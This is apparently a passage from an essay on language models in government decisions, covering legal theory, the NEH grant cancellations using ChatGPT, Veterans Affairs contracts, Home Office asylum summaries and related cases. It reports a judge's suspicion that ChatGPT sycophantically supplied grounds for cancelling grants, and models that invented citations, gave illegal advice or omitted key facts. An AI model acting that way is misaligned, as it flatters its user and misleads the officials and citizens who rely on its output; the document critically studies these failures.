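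In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) reaches a similar verdict on that right in European law. Its supporters have defended it on grounds ranging from accuracy to individual dignity, and he concludes that it has failed on all of them. He wants the law to foster human agency by other means, because putting humans in the loop is no longer enough to achieve it.

The critics are right about accuracy, because a human officer with six minutes per claim won't reach page 31 of the file. Dignity is harder to judge, but it is difficult to see how leaving Petra's file unread respects her more than having a machine read it.

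A right to a better decision does not settle who may decide. A retired officer's decisions bind nobody, even if they are better than average. A serving official also provides safeguards that accuracy does not. A tribunal can question her, her employer can discipline her, and she can refuse an instruction she believes is unlawful. An agency could keep the first two safeguards by making a named official answerable for the whole system, but the third is harder to replace. A minister who wants thousands of officers to apply an unlawful rule needs their cooperation, whereas changing a model's instructions may require only a few people to cooperate.

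### The case for delegation

Defenders of automation can also appeal to democracy. The legislature promised the benefit to everyone who qualifies, so a system that wrongly refuses fewer of them carries out the public's will more faithfully. Insisting on a slower and less accurate officer would make eligible people pay for a principle that they may not share. In its purest form, the argument is:

1. A procedure has authority to the extent that it achieves the right results.
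2. For some decisions, a model achieves them more often than officials do.
3. So for those decisions, the model has the better claim to authority.

The second step is an empirical claim that may well be true of some decisions, but the first is controversial. Danaher objects that it could justify cruelty to witnesses if cruelty produced more accurate verdicts. Its defenders can answer that the suffering is itself a bad result. The retired officer is a harder case for them, since nobody suffers and every claimant gets the right answer. They must either accept her decisions as binding or argue that letting people decide without being appointed would lead to bad results in the long run. The long-run argument is more plausible, but by making it they concede that results alone do not give a particular decision-maker the right to decide.

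There are also procedural arguments for automation. Danaher discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's claim that limiting officials' discretion protects minorities from unconscious bias, and that some unease about automation may come from a majority that benefits from that bias. Danaher doesn't endorse this, because people can build the same biases into software, but he agrees that a carefully designed system could be fairer than the officials it replaces.

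Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and David Lehr argued in 2017 that existing US legal principles leave agencies considerable room to decide by machine learning. Congress may delegate power if it supplies a principle to guide its use, and they reasoned that a learning algorithm meets this requirement because its goal must be stated with mathematical precision. In their view, people stay in charge because they choose the goal, and an algorithm, unlike a private company given public power, has no interests of its own. Their argument does not assume that only results matter.

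This is a good answer to the objection that delegation to software is impossible in principle. Under it, a statute could authorise Tomas's refusal. But it fits a system that an agency trains for one stated goal better than a language model that the agency rents. The developer chose the rented model's training goals, and the agency adds instructions in ordinary words. An instruction such as "Refuse late claims unless there was good reason" is no more precise than the act. The company that trains and updates the model also has interests of its own, even if the model has none.

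Defenders of automation add that officials' reasoning is opaque too. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) points out that when an examiner denies a disability claim, nobody can verify that the written reasons are the real ones, and even the examiner may not know. He calls human minds "true black boxes". Researchers can at least inspect a neural network's internal activity, although he accepts that current techniques reveal little about large models.

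Lazar replies that institutions can explain an official's decision without knowing what she was thinking, by showing what procedure she followed, what evidence she had, whether she treated similar cases alike, and whether she had the power to decide. This answers the charge of a double standard, but Lazar accepts that an agency could compile the same record for a model. Opacity therefore cannot justify a general ban on models unless it also disqualifies officials. The case for treating models and officials differently has to rest on answerability and on how many people one hidden choice can affect. Lazar gives the example of a company whose risk scores inform bail decisions across the United States. An instruction from its chief executive to its engineers could affect dozens of jurisdictions.

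### Which decisions a model could take

If neither a general ban nor a general permission is convincing, whether a model should be allowed to decide may depend on the kind of decision. Caputo grades administrative decisions by how much they depend on set criteria, technical expertise or contested values.

| Type | Examples | What AI could do | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Many cases, little discretion | Benefits, licences, permits | Match facts to criteria, flag unusual cases, explain each result | People must be able to understand and contest the result |
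| 2. Technical rules | Air quality standards, drug approvals | Summarise evidence, model the effects of a rule, make expert judgement easier to audit | Scientific uncertainty |
| 3. Trade-offs between contested values | Emissions against production, privacy against security | Set out the options and who would win or lose | The choice itself, which needs democratic approval |

The greatest danger Caputo sees in the last group is "values laundering", which means hiding a value judgement behind the apparent neutrality of a technical system. It can happen in routine work too. If an agency lowers the threshold at which its screening model flags people, the model misses fewer ineligible people but wrongly flags more eligible ones. The agency is then deciding how many wrongful refusals are acceptable to prevent one overpayment. That is a political decision, and an agency that explains a refusal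 by saying "the model flagged them" hides it. Caputo would require agencies to record how they made such choices. However, a model also brings value judgements from its training, which an agency may not know about and so could not record.

Petra's claim shows a difficulty with the grading. Benefits are in the group with little discretion, yet her case depends on what counts as a "good reason", which is a small value judgement. A strict officer affects only the people whose files she handles, but if a model applies the same strict standard to 10,000 hospital stays, the agency has acquired a general rule that nobody adopted. Under Caputo's partial remedy, the agency would have to give notice and explain the expected effect when a model update materially changes the outcomes, the reasoning or the groups affected. If the update changed the standard that the agency applies in practice, he would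 treat it as an amendment to the rule and require the legal process for one. This would detect a later change in how the model treats hospital stays more easily than strictness that was there from the start.

Caputo also thinks AI could make the state easier to scrutinise. In his account, governments took on experts to deal with complex problems, and courts, legislators and the public could no longer follow the substance of their work. Overseers checked procedure instead, and the procedures themselves became a burden. The recent revision of the US standard for fine particles in the air changed one number, but it took three years and involved 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble. A language model could explain such a proposal to the people it affects, group similar comments and help legislators question the record. It could also tell a claimant what evidence was missing, instead of sending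 a form letter that cites an obscure regulation, as happens today.

For systems that help make decisions, Caputo proposes a public file on each model's purpose, tests, errors and changes. If an agency had its system properly audited, courts would presume that the technical side of its decisions was reasonable unless a challenger found a specific flaw. Caputo says the plan would fail if the cost of auditing grew as fast as the complexity of the models, because the file would then only add paperwork.

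That is a fair test, but nobody has run it yet. Caputo acknowledges that an agency could use its explanatory chatbot for propaganda, stressing benefits and playing down drawbacks. The presumption in favour of audited systems could also disadvantage someone like Petra, who would know that the decision was wrong but probably not what was wrong with the model. Even a perfect understanding of the system would not by itself give her any power over it. Caputo treats scrutiny as a precondition of accountability, but accountability also requires someone who can overturn the decision or remove the people responsible.

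### Advisers that disagree in front of an assembly

A legislature could use language models for advice and keep every decision for itself. *Machine Advisors* (Špecián, 2024) asks whether models could replace human experts as advisers to democratic assemblies. Experts are scarce and expensive, and many struggle to explain their field to outsiders or connect it with other fields. They also face pressure from interest groups and colleagues. A model has biases too, but it has no career that such pressure could threaten. It is also available at any hour, can answer every member's questions at the same time and can rephrase an answer until the member understands it.

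Špecián worries less about confabulation than about models imposing their values. An adviser always has to choose what to mention first and what to leave out, and so can steer an assembly without saying anything false. He argues that debate and majority voting already protect assemblies against flawed human advisers and would also help against flawed models. His other proposed safeguards include training models specially for the role, helping members ask good questions, and having several models debate each other and give dissenting opinions.

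This arrangement largely avoids the problem of authority, because elected members still vote and voters can remove them. But a debate exposes only the points on which the advisers differ. Several copies of one model may omit the same thing, and three advisers who agree could be more persuasive than one without being better informed. Using models from different developers would help, as would including a human expert with the right to dissent. Špecián deliberately compares models with human advisers as alternatives and leaves mixed panels aside. A model's lack of career ambitions is also less reassuring when the assembly is debating how to tax or regulate the company that made the model.

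### Albania's Diella

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement, a role that goes beyond giving advice, at least in name. Verfassungsblog's *Accession by Algorithm* (2026) lists its tasks as evaluating procurement across the country, deciding who wins public tenders, digitising records and translating laws. Procurement has produced major corruption scandals in Albania, and supporters hope that software will apply the same standards to every bidder. The country also has a large backlog of legal work for its application to join the European Union. Rama said in 2023 that Albania had adopted only 500 of 3,484 European measures in ten years.

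These are serious reasons, and the electronic procurement system Albania introduced in the mid-2000s, which won praise for greater transparency, gives them some support. Translating laws also raises few problems of authority if lawyers check the text and parliament votes on it. Awarding a tender is different, because it spends public money and often involves weighing price against quality or local jobs.

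The title of minister does not establish how much Diella decides alone. Verfassungsblog's January 2026 account describes the role but gives no number of tenders Diella has awarded and no procedure for checking each award. If Diella only makes recommendations and officials choose the winners, the main risk is that officials can blame the software for an unpopular award. If Diella chooses the winners, a losing bidder needs to know who set the criteria and how each is weighted.

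The prime minister's office and executive agencies, such as the National Agency for Information Society, supervise the system. As of January 2026, no parliamentary body was responsible for it. Rama's Socialist Party has governed since 2013, and the opposition regards the use of AI in government as a tool of the ruling party. Better software would not remove that suspicion, because the government controls the system that is supposed to prevent corruption in its own contracts.

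Parliaments normally hold a minister to account by asking questions and, if the answers are bad enough, forcing a resignation. Diella could generate an answer to any question, but the threat of losing office would not affect it, and it has no information about why Rama's government set it up as it did. Members with questions about a tender would have to ask Rama or the officials who run the system. Verfassungsblog recommends pilot programmes under parliamentary oversight, independent audits, and legislation that identifies who is responsible for an AI system's actions. It also recommends that the government publish the values built into systems such as Diella and disclose whether they came from the state or from a partner such as Microsoft. A law that made a human minister answerable for every award would give parliament someone to question, even if Diella still evaluated the bids.

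## Court records and investigations of decisions already made

Outsiders cannot easily establish how much Albania's Diella decides alone. More is known about one set of American decisions, because a court made the government hand over its spreadsheets, emails and prompts, and the officials involved had to explain the decisions under oath. In the first days of April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had already awarded. In May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* that the cancellations were unlawful. They affected scholars and museums rather than benefit claimants, but the steps resemble those in Petra's claim: a short description, a category, a letter and a signature.

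### How the humanities grants ended

Congress created the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) in 1965 to support research, teaching and public programmes in the humanities. Agency staff and panels of scholars assess each grant proposal. Congress gave the final decision to the chairperson, who must normally hear first from a council that includes 26 private citizens. The agency had almost never cancelled an award. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only a couple of cases, and the cases he described involved grantees who had broken the terms of their grants.

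In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end, as far as the law allowed, grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice or "gender ideology". Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection with these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. Michael McDonald, the acting chairman, testified that the ratings were meant to identify grants that might be terminated. Staff were therefore already sorting grants for a political purpose before anyone used a chatbot.

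On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit in the Executive Office of the President, met the agency's leaders. Both men were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government, administered grants or judged a humanities project. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "melting pot", and had sorted grants into lists called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

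Fox then took each grant that staff had rated not applicable, gave ChatGPT the short description from the agency's spreadsheet, and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to respond factually in under 120 characters, starting with yes or no, followed by a brief explanation. He did not define DEI and admitted that he was unsure what ChatGPT understood by it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications.

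One of these grants would have paid the Boston Symphony Orchestra to digitise radio broadcasts of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979. ChatGPT classed it as DEI, with the explanation "Preserving and making accessible historical recordings promotes diversity, equity, and inclusion". Another would have digitised African-American newspapers from mid-twentieth-century California. ChatGPT classed that as DEI too, because it "contributes to inclusivity by preserving and sharing underrepresented voices". ChatGPT gave similar answers for an edition of ancient Roman laws, a history of the plastics industry's influence on building codes, and the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany.

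The wording of the prompt made such answers likely. Most projects about history or culture relate to diversity "at all" on some reading, and without a definition nothing ruled out the broadest one. The limit of 120 characters also left room for only about twenty words of explanation. The spreadsheet called this explanation a "DEI Rationale", but it was probably written to fit an answer already given. A language model writes its words in order, so an explanation that follows "Yes" cannot have contributed to the "Yes" unless the version Fox used wrote out some working first.

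McMahon also suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted grounds for cancelling grants, and had supplied them. That would be sycophancy, which is plausible, but the answers alone do not establish it because a model that isn't sycophantic could also say yes to such a broad question. Testing this would require giving the same model the same descriptions with a neutrally worded question and a definition, then counting how many answers changed.

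Fox merged ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings to make the final lists. Because he had used ChatGPT on grants that staff had cleared, each "yes" overrode a staff member's judgement. This second check could add grants to the list but not remove any, so it could not protect people whose grants staff had wrongly flagged. For example, if staff wrongly flag 10% of unrelated grants and a model wrongly flags 20% of the ones they clear, the merged list contains 28% of all unrelated grants (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20).

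McDonald saw the merged list, but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written the rationales. He later testified that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing grants to terminate. He still wrote to Fox on 1 April that there was no justification for cancelling a project when the rationale made clear that it had no DEI component, though he conceded that "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox both rejected McDonald's recommendation. On 31 March, Fox had told McDonald that they were "getting pressure from the top". According to Cavanaugh, no such pressure had come from the White House, and the message was a tactic to speed things up.

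At the NEH, no one person met all four conditions for human review.

| Condition | Fox and Cavanaugh | McDonald |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About three weeks for the whole portfolio, at a pace they set themselves | Days, under pressure from DOGE |
| Source material | Short descriptions, without the applications | A list of rationales whose origin he did not know |
| Competence | No experience of grants or the humanities | Head of the agency, able to spot rationales that made no sense |
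| Power to change the outcome | Yes | No |

McDonald's email is some evidence in favour of human reviewers. He knew the field and could tell that a twenty-word rationale was bad, which suggests that many of these errors were not subtle. His objection made no difference because the people who could have acted ignored it.

DOGE staff wrote the termination letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from addresses outside the agency's usual channels. On 3 April Fox reported that 1,208 of 1,220 notices to organisations had gone out. One version of the letter cited the agency's priorities, the president's agenda and a need to cut activities that no statute required. It did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. The orchestra could not have learned from this letter that a chatbot had connected the Boston Pops with diversity, so it had no specific error to contest.

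The cancellation lists contained about 1,477 grants, and DOGE spared only about 40 from the Biden years, largely for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein. When lawyers asked McDonald why one project with an inclusive purpose had survived while others had not, he did not know. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor, lost a $60,000 award for a book about a 1962 temple theft. She alleged that the NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her job to write it.

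### What the court decided

Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and individual grantees brought the lawsuit and won on three grounds: DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants, and the cancellations violated freedom of speech and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

McMahon reasoned that Congress had given power over NEH grants to the chairperson, and that a president cannot transfer that power by executive order. The orders in this case gave DOGE only an advisory role, and the government had told the Supreme Court in a different case that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory". McDonald's name on the letters, which McMahon called "a fig leaf", did not make them valid because he had not made the decisions.

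This resembles the case of the retired benefits officer whose correct decisions bind nobody, except that here someone else typed a serving official's name under the decisions. It is a strong finding against signatures that only look like decisions, but it rests on McDonald's unusual written concession that the choice was not his. An official who signs eighty refusals a day without reading the files still has the formal power to refuse, and a court could find that she made the decisions, however badly. Such nominal review is probably much more common, and the reasoning about DOGE does not settle whether it is lawful.

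The free speech ground depended on the purpose of the grants. The First Amendment to the US Constitution lets the government choose its own message, but the NEH pays for what private scholars and institutions want to express. The government replied that it need not subsidise every opinion, and cited cases in which Congress had limited what a programme would fund. McMahon answered that Congress had set no such limit here. It had told the NEH to support work that reflects the culture of minority and tribal communities, and to give "particular regard" to traditionally underrepresented scholars and institutions. The newspaper project lost its grant for a quality that counts in favour of an award under the statute. The court counted 1,057 grants that DOGE cancelled solely because of a perceived link to DEI.

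The equal protection ground concerned the groups that the projects were about. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the court found explicit classifications by race, sex, religion, ethnicity and national origin, among other traits, with no rational connection to a legitimate aim. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that DOGE had "blatantly used" such traits. In his testimony, for example, Fox defended cancelling a grant for a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust by saying that it amplified marginalised female voices. The model's output on that grant matched his judgement, and both were based on the criterion he had chosen.

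The government suggested that any discrimination by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing and not its own, an argument that will probably return in other cases. McMahon rejected it: "There is no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT." She compared the argument to that of a lawyer who files invented citations and then blames the chatbot. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could identify a grant he had kept after reading ChatGPT's rationale and disagreeing with it.

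The ruling does not ban AI in grant decisions. The judge found many of ChatGPT's answers incoherent and harshly criticized several, but their quality hardly affected the outcome. A perfect classifier would have spared the Boston Pops recordings but still flagged many projects about minorities, and cancelling those would have been just as unlawful. The same would be true if the projects had been identified by a keyword search or by a group of interns working for a week. People chose the criterion, and two of them used the model to apply it to a very large number of grants in three weeks without reading the applications.

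It would be much harder to prove that an agency had cancelled a grant *because* of a viewpoint if it had asked a model which grants were poor value and adopted the answers. The court would have no prompt containing a forbidden criterion, but the model's answers might still favour some viewpoints because of its training. On McMahon's reasoning, the agency would still be responsible for the result, since it chose the tool and used the output.

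The plaintiffs also argued that cancelling grants in bulk without considering each one was "arbitrary and capricious". American courts can set aside an agency's decision on that ground, for instance if the agency ignored an important part of the problem. McMahon did not decide the point, because recent Supreme Court orders had left it uncertain whether her court could hear such a claim about grants, and the other grounds were enough for her ruling. So her ruling does not establish that relying on a model's reading of a two-line description is, by itself, unlawful.

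The court ordered the government to rescind the cancellations and barred it from spending the money on anything else. It did not order payment, which may require a separate claim in another court. The government appealed on 6 July 2026 to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in late August. The American Council of Learned Societies (2026) gave a hearing date of 29 May for the plaintiffs' separate appeal over closed NEH offices and programmes.

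CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* (2026) reports that in a related case, on 16 November, the Supreme Court declined to hear the administration's appeal over cancelled grants to University of California researchers. Some of those grants also came from the NEH. The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026) notes that the refusal leaves in place a ruling that the cuts probably violated the First Amendment. McMahon had cited that ruling to support the claim that DEI is a viewpoint. However, the Supreme Court did not endorse the ruling by declining the appeal, and a ruling from the western states does not bind the Second Circuit.

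### Contracts for veterans' care

DOGE had also used a language model on contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and pays benefits for former members of the armed forces. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, obtained the code and some of its output and described them in June 2025. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in government or health care, had written a program that gave a model roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract. The model labelled a contract "munchable" if the department could supposedly do without it. ProPublica described the models as outdated and inexpensive.

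The program prompted the model to judge which services the department could provide for itself, but gave it no information about the department's staff or equipment. The judgment depended on facts outside the document, so even a careful reading could not have settled it. The opening pages of a contract may also not describe the work in full, so they could mislead without containing an error, as Petra's summary did.

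The program also used the model to extract each contract's value. The model listed more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Those entries add up to more than $34 billion, and checking the total might have exposed the error. In some cases the model had picked an irrelevant number from the page, and in others the program had given it an old version of the contract. The department could have taken the correct values from a public spending database without using a language model.

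The department said its staff reviewed each decision before ending a contract. The numbers are at least compatible with that. The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts, the department said it had ended nearly 600 in all, and ProPublica could match about two dozen of the cancelled contracts to the list. If staff had simply cancelled the contracts on the list, the overlap should eventually have been much larger. But the reporters didn't have complete information about cancellations, and some of the matches were worrying, including a contract to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research.

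A log of the review would help show whether staff checked the model's output. If they looked at 2,000 flags and rejected 1,500 of them with reasons, the model only roughly prioritized their reading, and its errors mostly wasted their time. If they rejected almost none, their review was probably nominal. At the NEH, the absence of even one rejected rationale counted against the government in court. An agency that relies on its reviewers therefore has good reason to record their disagreements with the model, even though a high number may look embarrassing.

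### Drafting rules with Gemini

An error in a regulation usually affects more people than an error in one contract, because it applies to everyone the regulation covers. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The report drew on internal records and on staff who had attended a demonstration, where a presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. The department hoped to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and had already used AI on a federal aviation rule that was still unpublished.

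According to meeting notes, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues, "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ." He wanted rules that were "good enough". That is an alarming standard for an agency that regulates aircraft and pipelines, but there is a reasonable case for some of the plan. Much of a regulation's explanatory text follows a template, and the process can take years, which delays the protection a safety rule provides. A draft has no legal force. Lawyers, engineers and the White House can correct it, and the public can usually comment before it becomes final.

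The protection those later checks give depends on what reviewers see. Reviewers can test a number in the draft against the engineering evidence, but they are less likely to notice an exception or a cost that Gemini left out, because a fluent draft focuses their discussion on what it contains. An engineer who would once have spent months on a rule and found the awkward cases along the way may now get a finished text and a deadline. Public comment can catch some of these omissions, but most people who live beside a pipeline don't have staff to read drafts closely, as airlines and pipeline companies do.

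Readers of a published rule cannot tell which passages a model drafted. If the department kept the prompts and each version of the text, an investigator could later tell whether an error came from Gemini, an official's instruction or a last-minute edit. Without these records, a mistake by Gemini would look the same as one by an official.

### Advice, a refunded report and accounts of force

New York City released a chatbot in 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. In March 2024 reporters at The Markup found that it advised that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that landlords did not have to accept tenants with housing vouchers. Both practices are illegal in the city. The chatbot only gave advice and did not decide cases, but an owner who followed it could have broken the law and harmed a worker or tenant. The city kept the chatbot online with stronger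 warnings. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut it down, calling it functionally unusable.

A warning to check the answer is of limited use here, because people ask such a chatbot to avoid reading the code themselves. Still, this was in one respect the easiest of these failures to find, because anyone could type in a question they already knew the answer to.

Australia's employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that automates penalties for welfare recipients who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a judgment in a Robodebt case. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used GPT-4o, and refunded part of its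 fee.

The department maintained that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. That may be true, since false references do not make a recommendation wrong. But readers rely on references to check the argument, and neither the firm that wrote the report nor the department that accepted it caught the invented ones. The episode also suggests that an agency's rules on AI need to cover the documents it buys.

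In November 2025, Judge Sara Ellis issued an opinion on the use of force by immigration agents in Chicago. In a footnote, she described body-camera video that showed an agent giving ChatGPT a brief sentence about an encounter and several images, and asking it to compile a narrative for his report. She wrote that this undermined the credibility of such reports and might explain their inaccuracy.

Supervisors, prosecutors and courts read an agent's report on his own use of force to learn what he saw and why he acted. ChatGPT had only a sentence and some pictures to work from, so whatever it added was a guess at what such reports usually contain, and they typically portray the force as justified. Software that corrects an agent's spelling does not raise this problem, and neither does a model that transcribes his dictated account, if he checks the transcript. The footnote documents at least one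 instance but cannot be used to estimate how many other agents did the same.

### Which failures come to light

The humanities case almost went ahead without the evidence about ChatGPT. McMahon suspended the cancellations in July 2025, mainly on free speech grounds. The limited record she had then did not mention ChatGPT, and she found that the plaintiffs had not yet shown that DOGE probably lacked authority. The government then filed 27 documents as the official record of its decision, none of which mentioned AI. In December McMahon ordered a proper search, and the government produced about 3,700 more documents. In February she made it hand over another 96 that it had tried to withhold, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

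The plaintiffs made the results public on 6 March 2026, when they asked for judgment, eleven months after the letters went out. The American Historical Association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026) describes depositions and records that detail DOGE's role, and the American Council of Learned Societies released both spreadsheets, the staff ratings and DOGE's review. The grantees had sued because they lost their money and suspected political motives. If the government had settled in the autumn, the prompt might never have become public.

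Each of the other cases also needed some stroke of luck or persistence.

| Case | How outsiders learned about the AI or its errors |
|---|---|
| Humanities grants | A judge ordered the government to produce documents and witnesses |
| Veterans Affairs contracts | Reporters obtained the code and its output |
| Transport rules | Reporters obtained internal records and spoke to staff |
| New York chatbot | Reporters asked it questions with known answers |
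| Deloitte report | An academic recognised that references were false |
| Force report | A body camera filmed the agent's request |

Records like these show how a failure happened, including who objected and who overruled them. A laboratory test of ChatGPT on grant descriptions would have revealed some strange classifications, but not that the acting chairman objected to them and was overruled.

Court records and investigations are almost no help in estimating how often language models fail in public-sector decisions. The number of known failures is roughly the number of uses, times the share that fail, times the share of failures that anyone discovers. Six known failures could come from 600 uses if 1% failed and every failure became public, or from 6,000 uses if 10% failed and only one failure in a hundred became public. Nobody has reliable figures for any of the three quantities, so a rise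 in known failures might mean that models are getting worse at this work, that agencies are using them more, or only that reporters are finding more of the failures.

The selection also affects which kinds of failure seem typical. Anyone with a library catalogue can expose an invented reference, but only someone with the file can discover that a summary left out a hospital letter, and usually only the agency and the claimant have it. Known cases are therefore likely to over-represent confabulations and under-represent omissions. The selection affects which victims become known, too. The NEH grantees had national associations, lawyers and a professional habit of reading documents closely. Petra has a polite refusal that cites the right section of the act, and she may well conclude that she was too late.

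These sources are also biased in the other direction, towards failures, as defenders of automation rightly point out. People rarely sue over correct decisions, and newspapers rarely report that a model summarised files without incident. An agency whose model worked well for two years would not appear in this section, and neither would the errors that tired officials made before the model was introduced. To estimate the error rate fairly, researchers have to sample decisions before knowing which ones went wrong.

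## Monitoring of systems in daily use

An agency that uses a language model every day could do this sampling itself, because it has the source files, the model's output and the decisions. The UK Home Office, the ministry that decides asylum claims, has done part of this with two tools. One summarises transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other, a chatbot, uses the ministry's policy notes to answer caseworkers' questions about conditions in the countries people have fled. Both run on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. All asylum caseworkers have had the chatbot since July 2025 and the summary tool since April 2026.

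### The pilot of the summary tool

In 2024 the Home Office tested the summary tool in two of its offices over two eight-week phases. It gave the tool to 60 caseworkers in the first phase and 45 in the second, while 15 colleagues worked without it in each phase. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Users spent an average of 23 minutes less on each transcript, a saving of 32%.

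In the Home Office pilot, technical specialists read every summary before any caseworker did and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. Assessors later reviewed a sample of the decisions and found a similar proportion sound in both groups. The Home Office concluded that the tool had neither improved nor harmed the decisions. But because caseworkers never saw the rejected summaries, the pilot provides no evidence on what happens when they receive a bad one. In daily use, almost nobody screens the summaries first. The Home Office also did not publish how many decisions its assessors sampled, so it is unclear how small a difference they could have detected.

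Screening every summary again would take a lot of time. A specialist who spent 72 minutes reading one transcript would use up the time saved on three cases.

Caseworkers had mixed opinions of the summaries. In a survey after the first phase, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. The Home Office also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. Only 26 people answered the survey, so the 23% is probably six caseworkers. None of the 11 users interviewed felt that a summary had influenced a decision. This is weak evidence that the summaries had no influence, because someone who misses a fact after reading a summary does not know that they missed it.

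The Home Office acknowledged most of these limits. It noted that it had picked the offices for their availability and that caseworkers reported their own times. It recommended continuous monitoring early in any rollout and a full evaluation afterwards.

### Spot checks since the rollout

Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries from daily use. The results are public because Open Rights Group, which campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, spent six months collecting them through freedom of information requests and questions from two members of Parliament. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22% of the summaries failed a first assessment, and that 30 of the 56 that went to a second assessment failed it.

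| | Pilot, 2024 | Daily use, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All of them, before use | 203 |
| Grounds for failing a summary | Inaccurate, or information missing | Not useful as an introduction to the case, or a low score for factual consistency |
| Share that failed | 9% | 22% at the first assessment, 15% at the second |

Open Rights Group stresses that both of the later figures are well above the pilot's 9%. That is a reason for concern, but the two sets of checks did not use the same standard. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, describes the current marking form, which has five criteria. One of them, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the interview's most important facts. Specialists score relevance, but a summary cannot fail because of a low score for it. In the pilot, missing information was a reason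 for removal, so some summaries that specialists would have removed in 2024 could pass in 2026. But a specialist might now fail an accurate summary for being badly organised. The true change could therefore be larger or smaller than the reported one.

The specialists passed 139 summaries and failed 45, which leaves 19 unaccounted for. If all 19 failed, the failure rate at the first assessment would be 32%.

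Open Rights Group's most quoted figure, that specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries, is an estimate. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, so the calculation uses its average caseload of 17,515 a month, or about 70,000 cases over four months. However, Norris (2026), the minister then responsible, said in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, that the tool went into operation on 27 April. Counting from that date, the share would be closer to 0.4%, and higher still if many cases had no summary.

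The main weakness is that the Home Office has not explained how it chose the 203 summaries, not that they were a small percentage of the total. A random sample of 203 would estimate the failure rate to within about six percentage points, however many summaries there were. But 22% is an overestimate if specialists looked at summaries that seemed doubtful, and an underestimate if they took easy cases from experienced teams.

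Caseworkers can also report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If the tool had produced only 10,000 summaries and 15% were bad, caseworkers would have received 1,500 bad ones. Illingworth is right that the seven reports are better evidence of how well the inbox works than of how good the summaries are.

### Omissions and the duty to read everything

Suppose an asylum seeker mentions on page 12 of her transcript that the police arrested her once and released her without charge. On page 38, while answering a question about her family, she adds that an officer told her brother they would come back for her. The summary reads: "The claimant was arrested once and released without charge." A caseworker could reasonably conclude that the police have lost interest in her, and refuse the claim.

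The same summary would be a good account of a different interview, in which nobody made a threat, so a caseworker who has only the summary cannot tell which of the two took place. As with Petra's file, page references would not reveal the gap. (The pilot version had none, because its designers wanted to keep it simple.)

The applicant is the person most likely to notice the missing threat. She can correct the record of her interview, but she does not see the summary, and the Home Office does not tell her that one exists. Norris said in April that the Home Office gives applicants no details of its processes or tools, and that AI had not changed this. His successor, Anna Turley, wrote in August that asylum seekers "are not specifically told AI has been used".

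Ministers reply that the summary is only an aid. Caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide, and routine quality checks assess whether they considered every document. After Open Rights Group published its findings, the Home Office repeated that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools "cannot be used in isolation" (Bot Mutiny, *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports*, 2026). The department also said that it regularly monitors the tools and will publish updated evaluations. It plans no independent audit for now because it says the tools are still at an early stage. The official borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's topics, but has not confirmed an inspection.

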